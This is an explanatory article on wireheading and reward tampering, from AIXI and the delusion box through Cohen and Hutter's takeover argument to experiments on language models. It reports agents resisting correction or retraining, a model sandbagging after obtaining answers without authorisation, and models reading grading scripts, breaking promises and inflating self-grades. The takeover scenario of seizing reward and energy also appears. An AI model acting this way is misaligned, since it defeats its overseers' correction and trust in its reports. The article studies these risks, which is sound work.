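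Everitt and his co-authors prove that a realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function. Hibbard had proved a weaker version in 2012, for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. But the proof covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still hack the chess program to make it report wins. For the same reason, a Gödel machine can protect its utility function and still use a delusion box.

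*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) analyses the two kinds of tampering separately. To stop an agent from tampering with its reward function, the paper recommends that the agent judge future plans by its current reward function, a principle the paper traces to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

One example is a grid world in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. Two other tiles are switches that determine whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent.

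| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function is in force at each future step | Sets both switches to positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current function, allowing for how a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its current function, as if that function would guide all its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or use the switches, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds |
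| By the user's intended function, which it tries to learn | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The rock collector has no reason to use the switches, but its goal makes it harder to correct. It has a reason to avoid the user, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't protect the function from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether correctability or protection from accidents matters more.

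The agent that learns the user's intended function seeks correction, but it may disregard a correction that it considers uninformative. To judge this well, it needs its designers to give it an accurate account of how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants.

These conclusions come from diagrams of what can cause what. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. The conclusions also hold only if the diagram is right. For example, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if others could read the reward function, and the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

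Tampering with the reward function's inputs needs a separate remedy. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Building on Hibbard's proposal, Everitt and colleagues use the agent's beliefs as the reward function's input instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows the diamonds are fake then gains nothing by adding them, as long as the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

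Retraining the agent's model can make that interpretation wrong. One version of the model might record 90% confidence that there is a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old version would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that accounts for such changes may try to stop its designers from retraining its model, even if the new model would be more accurate.

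## Does this mean that an optimally intelligent agent would not do what people want?

Several researchers, Hutter among them, have built on the delusion box to argue that a capable enough reward maximiser would stop serving the people who reward it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent takes whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward.
2. It can come to control the reward.
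3. Controlling the reward brings more of it than doing the task does.
4. Therefore the agent takes control of the reward, and does the task only if that happens to help.

Premise 1 is true of AIXI by definition, but premises 2 and 3 depend on the world. Premise 2 is false if the supervisor's cabinet stays locked, and premise 3 may be false if the transmitter soon burns the agent out. People who use the argument expect both of these premises to become more plausible as agents become more capable.

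### Capability without control

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, want a general AI that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer towards a particular one. People can steer a reward maximiser only while the task yields more reward than anything else the agent could do. They argue that an agent able to take over the world would break that condition, because it could neutralise anyone who might interfere and then give itself maximum reward for the rest of its life. They say that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it would eventually degenerate into "reward hijacking", citing Ring and Orseau. This reverses Hutter's 2003 expectation that AIXI would resist hacking its reward.

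Their alternative, Boxed Myopic AI or BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward. BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0. Nothing BoMAI causes outside the room can therefore raise that episode's reward.

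This makes premise 3 false for takeovers of the outside world. The operator inside the room still decides the reward, so BoMAI could gain by flattering or deceiving the operator. BoMAI is also about as impractical as AIXI. It learns partly by handing whole episodes to a human mentor. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it relies on the mentor less and less.

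### Why more evidence wouldn't correct the agent

A value learner treats reward as evidence about what people want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this evidence is ambiguous in a way the agent can never resolve in people's favour. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

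In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read, so the agent has two hypotheses about which one determines its reward. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper.

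That result rules out the box hypothesis. No experiment could rule out the camera hypothesis, because the agent learns about its reward only through the camera. In the corrupt-reward theorem, the agent also had two explanations that fit the same observations, but it couldn't tell them apart. This agent can do so by experiment, and the result supports the explanation its designers didn't intend.

The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words, they are:

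1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about how its world works.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
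6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to tampering, and the last two turn tampering into a catastrophe.

Much depends on how strong a bias assumption 3 allows. For example, suppose the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write down than the box hypothesis, so an agent with the universal prior initially considers it 1,024 times less likely. Honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and testing the camera hypothesis means giving up one step's honest reward. The test is then worthwhile if more than about 1,000 steps remain. If the difference were 100 bits, the agent would need about 10^30 steps, which is longer than any realistic horizon.

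Cohen grants that an agent that has only seen chess games could be hugely biased toward the hypothesis that the world is a chess board. That hypothesis is much simpler to specify than a model of the Earth that contains a computer, a simulated chess game and a memory cell that stores the reward. But he doesn't expect this bias to protect people for long, because most economically useful work happens in the real world, and an agent doing that work has to model it anyway.

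In the essay, which he wrote for a prize competition, he estimated the probability of each route to survival. His deliberately optimistic estimates add up to 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of an existential catastrophe. Only 10 of those 61 percentage points come from the possibility that at least one assumption fails for every dangerous agent that people build. These are one researcher's judgements, and a reader who doubts assumption 3 or 4 could reasonably consider that possibility much more likely.

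### Why the agent wouldn't sit idle

Cohen and Hutter argue that a wireheaded agent could still harm people, because even with the maximum reward it would act to keep receiving it. Asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference could all damage the camera its reward depends on, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth, and if it won, they would have none left to live on.

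The agent would keep going because protecting the camera increases the reward it can expect. With a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of the camera being destroyed at each step, the agent can expect about 1,000 more rewards. Cutting that chance to 1 in 10,000 raises the expected number to about 10,000. Ring and Orseau's box could not break, so in their model a deluded agent had only its own code to protect.

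A short horizon helps. With the same numbers, an agent that counts only the next ten steps would gain about 0.05 of a single reward from the extra protection, so it would have little reason to spend even one step on it. The 2022 paper considers this remedy, along with imitating people, quantilising, avoiding risk and inferring goals from human behaviour, and raises concerns about each. Cohen's essay also rejects Everitt and colleagues' proposal to feed the agent's beliefs into the reward function, because he thinks designers would have to supply an accurate model of the world, which nobody knows how to write.

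### Replacing reward with another goal

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, accepts the worry that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Wyeth and Hutter respond by dropping premise 1. They extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function. (Continuous means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make little difference.)

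Some candidate programs stop producing observations partway through, so a designer who drops reward has to decide how much a history that stops is worth. Stopping can be interpreted as death, and ordinary AIXI in effect gives zero reward from then on. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. A designer who assigned a high enough value to an early end could reverse that ranking.

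The extension doesn't by itself remove the incentive for self-delusion, because it also covers goals like that of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent.

### Was AIXI ever meant to behave well?

Hutter defined AIXI as a standard of capability, and nobody should expect such a standard to guarantee good conduct. By Legg and Hutter's measure, taking over the reward doesn't count against an agent's intelligence. This is consistent with the argument, which is aimed at people who hope that a better reward maximiser will also be better at the tasks they set it.

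The 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues shows that one can accept AIXI as a standard of intelligence without expecting it to do what people want. Its authors include Orseau, who helped devise the delusion box, as well as Wyeth, Legg and Hutter. They call Universal AI "theoretically well understood" and use it to give some formal grounding to their discussion of progress beyond human-level AI.

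Someone might still refuse to call an agent intelligent if it spends all its time protecting a reward signal stuck at its maximum. That would change the definition of "intelligent", but the agent would be just as good at protecting the signal.

### An agent outside its own world

Another objection is that AIXI is the wrong model for any machine that people could build. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei, who acts on his world from outside, like someone playing a video game, and Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. AIXI is a model of agents like Alexei. It is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of those environments contains AIXI itself. Rob Bensinger has also raised this objection, and in 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed a theory of agents that are part of their world.

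Most of the wireheading argument still holds despite this objection. Although AIXI can't represent its own computation, it can represent a camera, a cable or a supervisor's transmitter, because these are ordinary causes of its observations. It can therefore learn that some action raises its reward.

Predictions about self-protection are less well supported. AIXI could learn that a certain event would stop its rewards, but it cannot properly represent how hardware damage could make it choose badly. Ring and Orseau's second model partly addressed this by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code, and the reward maximiser still used the delusion box. An agent like Emmy also faces dangers that the argument leaves out. For example, while solving a problem, she might create a powerful subsystem that pursues its own goal.

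### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Hutter defined AIXI as an agent that pursues reward, but nobody specifies a neural network's goals this way. Training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely, and in 2022 Alex Turner argued that the resulting system need not pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite him in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. If that describes real systems, premise 1 is false for them and the argument doesn't apply to them.

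In his essay, Cohen responds to critics who hold this view. He agrees that a chess program could earn superhuman reward just by trying to win at chess. But he asks them to imagine an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that. He argues that an agent with this strategy would at least consider using it elsewhere and would find that it works there too.

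The critics also point out that people don't generally try to maximise their own dopamine. Cohen replies that this would matter only if people learned all their goals from reward, and he thinks innate drives such as sexual attraction show that they don't.

The video game example shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that training will make it pursue reward in every situation. A student can study the marking scheme before an exam without caring about marks for the rest of their life. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained system resembles this student or pursues reward everywhere.

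### Experiments on language models

Language models often exploit flaws in how people score them. This is called reward hacking. Wireheading is the narrower case in which the model controls the measurement itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests this by letting models set their own reward.

In one experiment, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, an external score determined the reward. In another, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In a third, it graded itself but the grade had no effect.

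When Llama's own grade determined its reward on the summarisation task, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With the external reward, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control of the reward accounts for only roughly 0.37 of the gap. Some of the remaining 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because accuracy was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

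The effect was smaller on clearer tasks such as classifying reviews, where the models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral overgraded itself on arithmetic but still got about 75% of it right, so wireheading didn't always keep the models from doing the task.

This is wireheading in the strict sense, because the number the model wrote was its reward. But Africa and Ting built premise 2 into the experiment by giving the model direct control of its reward. The training method makes any output that earns reward more likely, so it would push the grades up whether or not the model had a concept of reward. The experiment therefore doesn't answer Turner's objection.

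Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment that bears on this question. A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader and developers agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents in which they disagreed. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

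They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
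|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the first set didn't make it more dishonest. The second set made it much more honest, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

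The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single versus double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often as training progressed, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

These results support premise 1 for some trained models, at least on tasks like these. They don't show wireheading, because the model acted on its prediction of what the grader would reward and did not tamper with the grader. They also don't show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

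Højmark and colleagues also separate reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model could learn to skip difficult tests without learning to satisfy its grader in general. But the two seem to be linked. The researchers compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to reward-hack. When the grader's preferred coding style changed, the original model's use of that style shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, while the reward-hacking version's shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

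They describe other cases that come closer to tampering. On evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, some o3 checkpoints looked for the grading script and read it in up to a third of samples. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Stealing answers is reward hacking rather than tampering, since it leaves the measurement intact. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell. So at least one trained model has something like a concept of its grader and uses it to earn reward, though Turner could still be right that models don't *need* one.
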